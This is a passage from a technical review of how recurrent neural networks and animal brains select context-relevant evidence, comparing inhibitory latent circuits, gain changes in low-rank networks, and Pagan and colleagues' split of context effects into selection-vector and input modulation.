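In practice the relation is only approximate, because no fit is perfect and the task produces too few combinations of states and inputs to determine every coefficient. The derivation is also for states in which every unit is active, while inhibition in the example above works by silencing nodes. We should therefore rely more on directly comparing the connections than on the derivation.

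### The circuit inside one trained network

The main test used a network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. The network had six inputs, two each for context, motion and colour, and one output for each choice. The context cue ended 200 milliseconds before the evidence began, so the network had to hold the context in memory. Training penalised high firing rates.

This version of the task depends less on integration than the 2013 version. Given the published noise settings, a single 40-millisecond step of input would give the correct answer on about 81% of trials at the weakest coherence, 0.04. The network's units are also noisy, so averaging over time has some benefit. Still, the result is better evidence about selection than about integration.

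Langdon and Engel fitted a circuit with eight nodes, one for each input and output. Eight seems a reasonable number, because eight principal components captured 97.9% of the variance in the network's activity. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in test data ($r^2 = 0.96$). Its main connections were the eight in the table of the hand-built circuit. Each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant signal, and the sensory nodes excited the matching choice nodes.

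The network activity that a circuit is fitted to determines much of its connectivity, beyond what the task itself requires. To test this, the researchers shuffled the network's responses between trial conditions while keeping each trial's inputs and correct output, then fitted new circuits. These circuits still performed the task well, but their connections varied much more. In one example, the recurrent connections of two circuits fitted to the original responses had a correlation of 0.99, while those of a circuit fitted to shuffled responses had a correlation of 0.45 with the best original fit.

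They then calculated $Q^T W_{\text{rec}}\,Q$ and $Q^T W_{\text{in}}$ from the network's real connections, and the results had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted connections. This is strong evidence that the inhibitory pattern exists in the network, since the fitting procedure did not use the real connections. They also found that activity along the motion and colour axes was low when the corresponding signal was irrelevant, but this is a weaker test because those axes were fitted to follow the circuit's nodes.

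### Changing the connections

A pattern can exist in a network without affecting its choices, so Langdon and Engel changed the connections and measured the effect. To change the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by an amount $\epsilon$, they add

$$\epsilon\, q_i q_j^T$$

to the network's connection matrix. This is a rank-one change, meaning that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row. In the example with three units, strengthening the connection from node 2 to node 1 by 0.1 adds

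$$0.1\,q_1 q_2^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.048 & -0.036 & 0 \\ 0.064 & -0.048 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $Q^T$ on the left and $Q$ on the right gives 0.1 for the connection from node 2 to node 1 and zero for every other connection. One change in the small circuit therefore becomes a coordinated change in many connections of the large network, none of which has to be important on its own.

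In one test, weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made the small circuit use colour on motion trials. The corresponding change in the 50-unit network had a similar effect on its choices. On a plot of choices against motion and colour coherence, the boundary between left and right choices tilted, meaning that choices no longer depended on motion alone.

In the other test, they weakened the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node. Both the small circuit and the large network then chose right less often on colour trials.

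The test of inhibition is more informative than the test of the path from red evidence to the right choice. Any account of the task needs such a path, so damaging it would impair those choices under most theories. It is less obvious that weakening a pattern of inhibition would let colour affect motion trials, and the 2013 analysis of fixed points could not have predicted which connections to change. However, the test compares the shapes of two plots, and it shows that the inhibition contributes to selection but not that it accounts for all of it.

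The researchers also trained a linear decoder to read motion coherence from the network's activity, and compared its axis with the circuit's motion axis. The motion signal was equally strong along the decoder's axis in both contexts, but it was weak along the circuit's axis when motion was irrelevant. Pushing the activity along the circuit's axis shifted the network's choices on motion trials, while an equally large push along the decoder's axis had little effect. This agrees with what Saha and colleagues found for regression directions. Inhibition can therefore operate in a network even if a regression finds strong irrelevant signals in its activity.

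### Is the selection vector the same mechanism?

The 2013 network seemed to keep the irrelevant evidence but stop it from moving the state along the line attractor. Langdon and Engel argue that this account is a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. When they linearised their own networks, the largest eigenvalue was close to zero and the others had negative real parts, as an approximate line attractor requires. In each context, the relevant input overlapped more with the selection vector than the irrelevant input did.

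A part of the circuit is enough to test this argument. Let $s$ be the activity that colour evidence produces in the sensory nodes, and let $c$ be the position along the choice axis. Let $g$ be the slope of the sensory nodes' response, which is 1 when they are active and 0 when inhibition silences them. If the choice nodes hold their activity perfectly, then

$$\dot s = -s + g\,u, \qquad \dot c = a\,s,$$

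where $u$ is the colour input and $a$ is the strength of the excitation. In the order $(s, c)$, the selection vector is $(a, 1)$ and the input vector is $(g, 0)$. Their dot product is $ag$, so a pulse of colour evidence finally moves the state by $a$ in the colour context and by nothing in the motion context. The linear description does reproduce the circuit's selection.

However, the selection vector $(a,1)$ is the same in both contexts, and the input vector changes. This is input modulation, the opposite of the mechanism that Mante and colleagues described. If we write the same circuit in terms of the nodes' activations before the threshold, the input vector is $(1,0)$ in both contexts and the selection vector is $(ag,1)$, which changes between contexts. The same circuit, making the same choices, can therefore be labelled as input modulation or selection-vector modulation, depending on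 which variables we linearise.

Pagan and colleagues, who linearise in terms of firing rates, classify an idealised latent circuit as pure input modulation. This is apparently the circuit in a preprint by Langdon and Engel (2022). The modulation is indirect, because the input vector changes at right angles to the choice axis. They classify the 2013 network as pure selection vector modulation. If both classifications are right, the two networks select evidence in different ways, even though a linear analysis can describe both. Pagan and colleagues also object that the latent circuit covers only a small part of the possible solutions and so can't explain why individual rats differ.

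This result depends on the circuit being idealised. If the sensory nodes also excite themselves with strength 0.5, the selection vector is $(2a, 1)$ when the nodes are active and $(a, 1)$ when they are silent. Under Pagan and colleagues' averaging, 75% of the difference between the contexts then comes from the change in the input and 25% from the change in the selection vector. A fitted circuit with such connections could therefore be a mixture of the two.

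Langdon and Engel's 2025 paper doesn't cite this criticism, and its measurement doesn't resolve it, because the overlap between an irrelevant input and the selection vector can shrink if either one changes.

Zhang and colleagues make the relation between circuits and selection vectors more exact. They describe a low-rank network as a small graph of task variables, and calculate the total effect of an input on the decision by following the paths through the graph. If evidence can reach the decision directly or through an intermediate variable, its total effect is

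$$E_{\text{total}} = E_{\text{input}\to\text{decision}} + E_{\text{input}\to\text{intermediate}} \times E_{\text{intermediate}\to\text{decision}}.$$

In the inhibitory circuit, the sensory node is the intermediate variable and there is no direct path, so the total is $g \times a$. Context can make the total zero by changing either $g$, which affects how the input enters the network, or $a$, which affects what the network does with the input afterwards. Changing $a$ is selection vector modulation. Zhang and colleagues showed that the selection vector calculated from these paths agrees with the one from the usual linear analysis, so a small circuit can determine a selection vector exactly.

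### A different small circuit in other networks

Different circuits can have the same selection vector. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, applied the latent circuit method to networks whose units had different response curves. Networks with rectified linear units (zero for negative input, linear above that) and networks with S-shaped response curves between 0 and 1 both inhibited the irrelevant nodes. Networks with hyperbolic tangent units, which Mante and colleagues used, had a different solution.

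In these networks, the context input pushes the relevant nodes to the negative flat end of the curve and the irrelevant nodes to the positive flat end. Before the evidence arrives, their effects on the output cancel. For example, if the relevant node has an activation of −2 and the irrelevant node an activation of +2, their outputs are −0.96 and +0.96. Adding 1 to the relevant node's activation raises its output by 0.20. The same increase raises the irrelevant node's output by only 0.03, because that node is already so active that its output is close to its maximum.

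The two circuits differ most when the irrelevant signal is very strong. In the saturated circuit, no input can raise the irrelevant node's output by as much as 0.04. In the inhibitory circuit, a strong enough input overcomes the inhibition. With the inhibition of 0.7 from the first example, a colour coherence of −1 gives the green node an input of 1 and an activity of 0.3, which would outweigh the motion signal of 0.04.

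Tolmachev and Engel found this difference in the full networks. When irrelevant signals were stronger than any in training, they influenced the choices of the rectifying and S-shaped networks but not those of the hyperbolic tangent networks. The circuit account has the advantage of predicting this, because a linear analysis around one state is only reliable for small inputs. They argue that the inhibitory circuit behaves more like people, who make more errors in the Stroop task when the word conflicts with the ink colour. Hyperbolic tangent units can also have negative firing rates, unlike real neurons.

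The small circuits captured less of the activity in rectifying networks than in hyperbolic tangent networks. With eight nodes, they explained 81% of the variance in activity in rectifying networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units and 71% in those without, compared with 92% and 89% in hyperbolic tangent networks. All of the circuits explained 95% to 97% of the variance in the task output.

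Langdon and Engel found the inhibitory mechanism in all 200 rectifying networks they trained from different random connections, and also in networks they trained with a smooth version of the rectifying curve. Apart from the dispute about labels, their claim that the selection vector describes the inhibitory circuit therefore holds for their own kind of network. The 2013 network probably relied on saturation. The penalty on firing rates may also have encouraged inhibition, because silencing unneeded units reduces the penalty.

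A good fit to activity can't by itself show how a network selects the relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues constructed two networks with identical activity, one that used input modulation and another that used selection vector modulation. In a trained network, researchers can compare a fitted circuit with the actual connections and change those connections to test it. Langdon and Engel also fitted their model to the 2013 monkey recordings and again found inhibition of the irrelevant evidence, but they could not run these checks on the recorded neurons.

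## The view that groups of units change their gain with context

The inhibitory circuit in the previous section silences the irrelevant nodes, which reduces their gain (the slope of their response curves) to zero. Smaller changes in gain can also select evidence if they affect some groups of units more than others. In low-rank networks, we can calculate exactly how much of each signal reaches the decision after these changes.

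### From many units to one variable

In the simplest low-rank network, which has rank one, the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{m_i n_j}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of units. With 512 units, 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 connections. A network of rank $R$ adds up $R$ such patterns, each with its own $m$ and $n$.

The recurrent input to unit $i$ is then

$$\sum_j J_{ij}\,h(x_j) = m_i \times \frac1N\sum_j n_j\,h(x_j).$$

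The sum on the right is the same for every unit, so the recurrent connections pass on a single number, however many units there are. Each unit multiplies that number by its own $m_i$. For example, if three units have firing rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and $n = (3, 0, 3)$, the sum is $(1.5 + 0 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6$. If $m = (1, 2, -1)$, the units receive 0.6, 1.2 and −0.6.

Let $\kappa$ be this number smoothed over the units' time constant $\tau$, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the two signals smoothed in the same way. Once the initial state has faded, the activation of each unit is

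$$x_i = c_i + \kappa\,m_i + v_A I^A_i + v_B I^B_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the input from the cue, and $I^A_i$ and $I^B_i$ are the strengths of the unit's connections from the two signals. Since $v_A$ and $v_B$ only follow the inputs, $\kappa$ is the one variable that can accumulate evidence. It follows

$$\tau\dot\kappa = -\kappa + \frac1N\sum_j n_j\,h(x_j).$$

If $\kappa$ and the signals are small, we can linearise around the state that the cue sets up. Let $g_j = h'(c_j)$ be the gain of unit $j$ in that state. The cue also contributes a constant term, which was close to zero in the rank-one networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. Leaving it out gives

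$$\tau\dot\kappa = (E_\kappa - 1)\,\kappa + E_A v_A + E_B v_B,$$

$$E_\kappa = \frac1N\sum_j g_j n_j m_j, \qquad E_A = \frac1N\sum_j g_j n_j I^A_j, \qquad E_B = \frac1N\sum_j g_j n_j I^B_j.$$

If $E_\kappa = 1$, $\kappa$ neither decays nor grows by itself, so it adds up the evidence. $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the weights of the two signals in that total. The connections stay fixed, but the gains depend on the cue, so $E_A$ and $E_B$ can depend on it too.

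The term $v_B I^B_i$ moves the units' activations equally in both contexts even if $E_B$ is zero, so this kind of selection is compatible with the irrelevant signals in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

### Two groups with gains of 1 and 0.1

If all the units belong to one group, meaning their values of $m$, $n$, $c$, $I^A$ and $I^B$ come from one Gaussian distribution with mean zero, then every weight is the average gain times a fixed overlap, so $E_A = g\,\sigma_A$ and $E_B = g\,\sigma_B$. The cue can change $g$, but the ratio of the two weights stays the same, so the network can't favour A in one context and B in the other. A change in $g$ would also change $E_\kappa$ and disrupt the integration.

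With two groups of units, the cue can change the ratio of the two signals' effects on the decision. Suppose half of the units carry signal A into the decision, with an average $n_j I^A_j$ of 2, and the other half carry signal B in the same way. The cue for context A leaves the first group near the steepest part of its curve, with a gain of 1, and pushes the second to a gain of 0.1. For a hyperbolic tangent, the slope is 0.1 at an activation of about ±1.82, where the unit's output is 95% of its maximum. The cue can push half of the second group up and half down, so that the push favours neither choice.

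| Context | Gain of group 1 | Gain of group 2 | Weight of A | Weight of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | ½ × 1 × 2 = 1 | ½ × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | ½ × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 | ½ × 1 × 2 = 1 |

This network still lets a tenth of the irrelevant signal into the total, the same leak as in the first section.

The network can remove the leak without lowering the gain any further, by sending each signal through both groups with opposite signs. Let signal A have an average overlap of 2.02 in group 1 and −0.202 in group 2. Its weight is then

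$$\tfrac12(1 \times 2.02 - 0.1 \times 0.202) = 1$$

in context A, and

$$\tfrac12(0.1 \times 2.02 - 1 \times 0.202) = 0$$

in context B. The cancellation depends on the gains being right. If the quiet group's gain were 0.2 instead of 0.1, a tenth of the irrelevant signal would leak in again.

The network also has to keep $E_\kappa$ at 1 in both contexts. It can do this if both groups contribute equally to the feedback that holds the total, because swapping their gains then leaves $E_\kappa$ unchanged. If only group 1 contributed, $E_\kappa$ would fall to 0.1 in context B, and with a time constant of 100 milliseconds the stored evidence would fade within about a tenth of a second.

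### An earlier network with a movable threshold

Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic laid much of the groundwork for this theory in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*. Their networks add random connections to the low-rank ones. The random connections make each unit respond differently, and if they are strong enough, the activity becomes chaotic. The error they add to the output shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of units.

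A rank-two network designed by hand for the context-dependent task selects evidence without separate groups of units. In this version of the task, the network should respond only if the average of the relevant signal exceeds 0.5. Each signal has its own connectivity pattern, whose vector $n$ overlaps with the signal's input direction and whose vector $m$ overlaps with the output weights.

Within each pattern, $m$ and $n$ also overlap so strongly that activity feeds back on itself and the network has two stable states, low and high. A strong enough signal eliminates the low state, and the network jumps to the high one, which produces the response. The cue adds input along the direction that $m$ and $n$ share, which changes how strong the signal must be to cause the jump. In context B, the threshold for signal A is so high that A leaves the network in the low state.

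The network averages out noise because it is close to having a ring of fixed points. Two patterns of equal strength would produce such a ring. Because the two patterns share an output direction, the network has two stable states instead, but activity still moves slowly where the ring would have been. It travels along one side in context A and along the other in context B.

This design probably fails when an irrelevant signal is strong enough to cross even the raised threshold. It also solves an easier problem than the 2013 network did, because it only has to detect a signal, not report its sign. Still, it shows that selection does not always require groups. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) extended the theory from such single-population networks to networks with several groups, each with its own connection statistics.

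### Which tasks need groups

In 2022, Alexis Dubreuil, Adrian Valente and colleagues used five common tasks to study when trained networks rely on groups of units. *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, by Márton, Zhou and Rajan, reviews their study. The main test resembles the one that Barbosa and colleagues used on their network. Dubreuil's team fitted a single Gaussian distribution to a trained network's values of $m$, $n$ and the input weights, then replaced the network's units with random ones drawn from that distribution. This surrogate network keeps the average overlaps between these values but loses any groups.

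Of the five tasks, the surrogates did worse than the originals only on the context-dependent task and on delayed match-to-sample, in which the network has to report whether a second stimulus matches an earlier one. A single group was enough for the other three, including a plain decision about one noisy signal.

An earlier version of the work, by Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, lists the smallest rank and number of groups for four tasks:

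| Task | Rank | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the direction of moving dots | 1 | 1 |
| Judge one of two signals, depending on context | 1 | 2 |
| Compare two remembered quantities | 2 | 1 |
| Compare two remembered objects | 2 | 2 |

The rank of the recurrent connections is the number of variables they can hold, while groups let an input change how those variables behave. The context-dependent task needs only one stored variable, the total evidence, but it needs two groups because the cue has to change which evidence is added to the total.

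Márton and colleagues suggest that this could explain a disagreement between animal studies. One study found no distinct groups of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of animals that combined evidence from two senses. Another found clear groups in the prefrontal cortex of rats that discriminated odours. The results may differ because of the tasks, but the studies also examined different brain areas.

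### Looking for the groups in other networks and in monkeys

A network with no limit on its rank might not use groups at all. To find out, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic trained such networks on the context-dependent task and then fitted low-rank networks to their activity (*Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*). Each unit of the fitted network corresponds to one unit of the original.

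A rank-one network reproduced the activity well. Truncating the original connection matrix to its largest components gave a similar fit only at rank 4 or 5. The fitted network also performed the task with the original output weights, although the researchers had not fitted it to the output.

The method can't recover every connection, because $n$ affects the dynamics only through its overlaps with $m$ and the input vectors. When Valente and colleagues tested the method on known rank-one connections, the fitted and true connections had a correlation of only 0.57. After they removed the parts of $n$ that don't affect the dynamics, the correlation was 0.99.

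Sorting the units of the fitted network by their connections revealed two groups with strong input from the cues. The cues moved these groups to different places on the response curve and changed their gains in opposite ways. Silencing either group reduced accuracy in only one context, a different one for each group. Silencing the same units in the original network had the same effect, even though the groups did not stand out in that network's context connections. This is strong evidence for the gain mechanism in these networks, because the fitted network predicted the effect of damage to the original network without being fitted to its connections.

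The same method gave less clear results for the 2013 monkey recordings. Valente and colleagues fitted the average responses of 727 neurons from monkey A and 574 from monkey F, leaving out eight of the 72 conditions to test the fit. Rank-one networks explained 66% of the variance in the left-out conditions for monkey A and 57% for monkey F, and higher ranks added little. In both animals, a minority of neurons had large fitted weights. Silencing all the other units in the fitted network (570 of 727 for monkey A) did not significantly impair the network's performance.

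The recordings are compatible with a single accumulated variable and fixed input connections, but the fits did not show the two clearly separated groups of units found in the artificial networks. The fitting procedure also assumed that the recorded area itself generates the choice signal, so a good fit can't confirm that it does.

### Why one pattern can't turn the selection vector

A rank-one network can select evidence only through input modulation, if we describe its state by its firing rates. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof. Let $G$ be the matrix with the units' gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Near a slow point, the firing rates follow a linear system with the matrix

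$$M = -1 + \frac1N\,G\,m\,n^T,$$

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. Multiplying from the left by $n^T$ gives

$$n^T M = \left(\frac{n^T G\,m}{N} - 1\right) n^T = (E_\kappa - 1)\,n^T.$$

Since $E_\kappa$ is close to 1 in a network that integrates, $n$ is a left eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero. The selection vector therefore points along $n$, which is a fixed set of connections and keeps the same direction when the cue changes. The input vector for signal A is $G I^A$, which changes with the gains.

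Zhang and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks of 512 units on a version of the rats' task. The selection vector kept its direction across contexts, while each input vector turned towards the selection vector when its signal was relevant and away when it was not. Targeted dimensionality reduction still showed a clear representation of the irrelevant signal in the networks' activity.

As with the inhibitory circuit, whether a network counts as using selection vector modulation depends on which variables we use. For activations, the cue changes the left eigenvector, $Gn$, but not the input vector, $I^A$, so the same rank-one network would count as using only selection vector modulation. The rank condition therefore doesn't conflict with the 2013 analysis, which used activations.

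### Building either mechanism, or both

To get selection vector modulation in terms of firing rates, the network needs somewhere to put the evidence before it reaches the decision. Zhang and colleagues added one pattern per signal, which makes the rank three. Each new pattern holds an intermediate variable that receives its signal and passes it on to the decision. The selection vector becomes proportional to

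$$n_{dv} + E_{1\to dv}\,n_1 + E_{2\to dv}\,n_2,$$

where $n_{dv}$ belongs to the decision pattern, $n_1$ and $n_2$ to the intermediate patterns, and $E_{1\to dv}$ and $E_{2\to dv}$ are the strengths of the links from the intermediate variables to the decision. The three vectors are fixed, but the cue can change the strengths, so their sum turns.

These hand-built networks have 30,000 units in three equal groups. The first group receives no cue. It carries the signals to the intermediate variables with strength $\beta$, and its feedback holds the running total. The other two groups carry the intermediate variables to the decision with strength $\eta$ and can also carry the signals directly to the decision with strength $\alpha$. Each cue lowers the gain of one of these two groups.

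The cue doesn't need to lower the gain much. For the published settings, the average gain works out at about 0.61 in the group that receives the cue, compared with 1 in the other. Opposite signs in the two groups then cancel the irrelevant signal, as in the example with gains of 1 and 0.1. The irrelevant links have a strength of zero, so the relevant signal's total weight $\alpha + \beta\eta$ divides into the two mechanisms:

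| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Input modulation | Selection vector modulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Barbosa and colleagues' model of the rat auditory cortex is related to these networks because both rely on gain changes in groups of units.

### A signature in the response to a pulse

An intermediate variable leaves a mark on the timing of the activity. Suppose a single pulse of evidence arrives at time zero, every link on its path has a strength of 1, and the time constant is 100 milliseconds. The equations of Zhang and colleagues then give these values:

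| Time after the pulse | 0 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input variable | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Intermediate variable | 0 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Decision, by the direct path | 0 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Decision, through the intermediate variable | 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

After a pulse, the input variable only decays and the decision variable only grows. The intermediate variable rises and then falls, so the activity of units involved in it should also rise and then fall.

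Zhang and colleagues turned this into an index. They used regression to estimate each unit's response kernel, the effect of one pulse on its firing rate at each later moment. They then decomposed the kernels of all the units into a few shared time courses. One was persistent and reflected the choice, and the others were transient. The index is the share of the transient variance that the first transient time course does not explain.

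To test it, they trained networks of 128 units with no limit on rank, using 20 settings of a penalty on large connections. Across 3,892 cases, the index had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation. That share also rose with the effective dimension of the connection matrix (rank correlation 0.92). The effective dimension is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 3 for three equally strong patterns and 1.02 if two of the three are a tenth as strong as the first.

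They expected this relation because a network with more intermediate variables has more links that the cue could change after the evidence has entered. With one intermediate variable, one of the three possible links along the path to the decision is of this kind, compared with 55 of 66 with ten. The count doesn't determine which links training will use, but the trained networks followed the prediction. A stronger penalty made the networks more like rank-one networks, so the mechanism depended partly on a setting the experimenter chose. The results were similar with softplus units, whose gain falls towards zero under inhibition but which don't saturate at high activity.

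The index can fail when a network contains activity that it doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues added a second set of units to 75 trained networks. The added units had random connections among themselves and no connection to the original units or the output. The networks selected evidence exactly as before, but the extra activity disrupted the index.

Their two networks with identical activity, mentioned in the previous section, show why no index of this sort can be certain. Both contain the same two intermediate variables for one signal. The first variable receives the signal in both contexts, and the second receives it only when it is relevant. In one network, the decision takes its evidence from the second variable, so the network uses input modulation. In the other, the decision takes its evidence from the first variable through a link that the cue switches off when the signal is irrelevant,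 so the network uses selection vector modulation. The networks differ only in their connections to the decision.

The index worked in the trained networks because nearly all of their activity served the task. Zhang and colleagues checked this by searching for activity that they could remove without changing the output, and they expect brain areas to contain much more such activity. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) points out that how much of a real circuit's connectivity is structured remains poorly understood. Applying the index to a brain would therefore also require experiments that perturb the neurons or trace their connections.

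## The view that there is a space of solutions and individuals differ

Pagan and colleagues treat the mechanisms described so far, which researchers usually present as rivals, as points in a single space of solutions, and argue that individual animals occupy different points. Their rats all performed the task well, but the effect of context on neurons and choices developed at different speeds in different rats. Valerio Mante and David Sussillo, the first two authors of the 2013 study, also co-wrote this one, which revises their earlier suggestion that the brain selects evidence by changing the selection vector.

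### Splitting the effect of context into three parts

In a linear system with a line attractor, a pulse that first pushes the state along the input vector $\mathbf i$ finally moves it $\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i$ along the line, where $\mathbf s$ is the selection vector. Let the subscript $R$ mark the context in which the pulse is relevant and $I$ the context in which it is irrelevant. A network that selects evidence must satisfy

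$$\Delta(\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i) = \mathbf s_R\cdot\mathbf i_R - \mathbf s_I\cdot\mathbf i_I > 0.$$

The input vector, the selection vector or both can differ between contexts. To separate their contributions, let $\bar{\mathbf s}$ and $\bar{\mathbf i}$ be the averages over the two contexts, and let $\Delta\mathbf s$ and $\Delta\mathbf i$ be the differences, relevant minus irrelevant. Then $\mathbf s_R = \bar{\mathbf s} + \tfrac12\Delta\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf s_I = \bar{\mathbf s} - \tfrac12\Delta\mathbf s$, and the same holds for $\mathbf i$. If we multiply out the two dot products and subtract, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

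$$\Delta(\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i) = \bar{\mathbf s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf i + \Delta\mathbf s\cdot\bar{\mathbf i}.$$

The term with $\Delta\mathbf i$ is input modulation, and the term with $\Delta\mathbf s$ is selection vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues then divide $\Delta\mathbf i$ into a part parallel to the choice axis and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\Delta(\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i) = \underbrace{\Delta\mathbf s\cdot\bar{\mathbf i}}_{\text{selection vector modulation}} + \underbrace{\bar{\mathbf s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf i_\parallel}_{\text{direct input modulation}} + \underbrace{\bar{\mathbf s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf i_\perp}_{\text{indirect input modulation}}.$$

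The formula is easier to use in a plane whose choice axis is $(1,0)$. The dot product of the selection vector with the choice axis must be 1, so the selection vector has the form $(1,k)$. If the input vector is $(a,b)$, the pulse eventually moves the state by $a + kb$, and the three parts are $\bar b\,\Delta k$, $\Delta a$ and $\bar k\,\Delta b$.

### Three ways to reach the same result

Here is a pure case of each mechanism. In all three, a relevant pulse ends up moving the state by 1 and an irrelevant pulse by 0. The arrows go from the relevant to the irrelevant context.

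| Mechanism | Selection vector | Input vector | Final movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection vector modulation | (1, 0.5) → (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1) → (0.5, 1) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 → 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | (1, 1) → (0, 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 → 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 0.5) → (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) → (0.5, −1) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 → 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

With selection vector modulation, the pulse pushes the state in the same direction in both contexts, and the recurrent dynamics then carry it forwards or back depending on the context. With direct input modulation, the irrelevant pulse pushes the state off the choice axis but not along it, so the irrelevant evidence remains visible in the network's activity. With indirect input modulation, the pulse initially moves the state 0.5 along the axis in both contexts but pushes it off the axis in opposite directions,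 so the same recurrent dynamics take it to different places.

A complete reversal of the off-axis push would be easy to see in recordings, but it can be hard to see in a network with more dimensions. Suppose the selection vector is $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and the input vector changes from $(0.5, 1, 6)$ to $(0.5, -1, 6)$. The final movements are still 1 and 0, but the two input vectors have the same length and are only about 19 degrees apart, because most of the pulse lies in a direction that doesn't affect the decision. An analyst who looked only for a large change in the input would probably conclude that it stays the same.

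Early selection is a special case in which the irrelevant input vector is zero. Pagan and colleagues point out that it can be direct or indirect. The whole effect is direct if the selection vector is $(1,0)$ and the input changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$, and indirect if the selection vector is $(1,1)$ and the input changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$.

They also show that the size of an input vector can be a misleading guide to its effect on the decision. With a selection vector of $(1,1)$, an input of $(0.5,0.5)$ moves the decision by 1, while an input of $(2,-2)$, which is four times as long, doesn't move it. Finding a weak irrelevant signal in a decision area is therefore poor evidence that its weakness keeps it from affecting the choice.

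### The triangle of mixtures

A network can combine the three mechanisms. For example, let the selection vector change from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ and the input vector from $(0.4, 0.6)$ to $(0, 0.2)$. The final movements are again 1 and 0. Selection vector modulation contributes 0.4 of the difference, direct input modulation 0.4 and indirect input modulation 0.2.

Pagan and colleagues plot such shares as a point in a triangle. The corners stand for pure selection vector modulation (bottom left), pure indirect input modulation (bottom right) and pure direct input modulation (top). The example above lies 40% of the way up. A network can use a different mixture for each signal, so motion and colour each need their own point, as do location and frequency in the rats' version.

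A solution's position in the triangle affects where in the brain the context could act. At the bottom left corner, the context has to act inside the area that integrates the evidence, because that area's recurrent dynamics change. Along the right edge, where only the inputs change, the context could act in sensory areas, on the pathways between areas, or on the gains of units inside the integrating area, as it does in the rank-one networks.

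The published models occupy different places. The 2013 network belongs at the bottom left, the idealised latent circuit at the bottom right and the rank-one networks along the right edge. A recurrent model by Flesch and colleagues lies halfway up the left edge. In that model, each of four units keeps its own running total by exciting itself, and the cue silences the two units for the irrelevant signal. A silenced unit neither receives evidence nor holds a total, so the cue changes both its input and its recurrent dynamics.

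The model by Flesch and colleagues also illustrates that the split depends on a convention. Suppose that the input and the selection vector are single numbers that both fall from 1 to 0 when the evidence becomes irrelevant. Either change alone would block the evidence, and averaging over contexts gives each half the credit. Measuring the effect of the input change with the relevant context's selection vector instead would give the input change all the credit.

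The shares can also be negative. For example, if the selection vector changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$ and the input from $(0.4, 0.6)$ to $(0.6, 0.6)$, the final movement is 1 for the relevant pulse and 0 for the irrelevant one. But the irrelevant pulse at first pushes the state further along the choice axis, so direct input modulation contributes −20% and selection vector modulation 120%. This solution therefore lies outside the triangle.

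### Why the 2013 analysis could find only one mechanism

The triangle is useful only if we describe the network by its firing rates. In terms of activations, the cue never changes the input vector of a network with fixed input connections, so the 2013 analysis could only have found selection vector modulation. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) relate the two descriptions in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the units' gains in one context, small changes in the firing rates $\mathbf r$ and the activations $\mathbf x$ satisfy $\mathbf r = D\mathbf x$. If the selection vector for the firing rates is $\mathbf s_r$, the one for the activations is $D\mathbf s_r$. Both descriptions give the same final movement for a pulse and differ only in how it is divided between the input and selection vectors.

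Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 newly trained networks, this time using firing rates, and most of the networks still lay near the bottom left corner. The original classification was therefore about right for trained networks.

### Building a network for any point in the triangle

To find out whether networks elsewhere in the triangle could also perform the task, Pagan and colleagues changed the sensory input connections of trained networks, each with 100 hyperbolic tangent units. They kept the recurrent and cue connections the same. The fixed points between pulses depend only on those connections, so changing the sensory connections does not affect the choice axis, the selection vectors or the gains.

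Let $\mathbf w$ hold the strength of the connection from one signal to each unit, and let $\mathbf g$ hold the units' gains. The input vector is then $\mathbf w\odot\mathbf g$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If $\boldsymbol\rho$ is the choice axis and $\bar{\mathbf s}_\perp$ is the part of the average selection vector perpendicular to it, the three parts are

$$\mathbf w\cdot(\Delta\mathbf s\odot\bar{\mathbf g}), \qquad \mathbf w\cdot(\Delta\mathbf g\odot\boldsymbol\rho), \qquad \mathbf w\cdot(\Delta\mathbf g\odot\bar{\mathbf s}_\perp),$$

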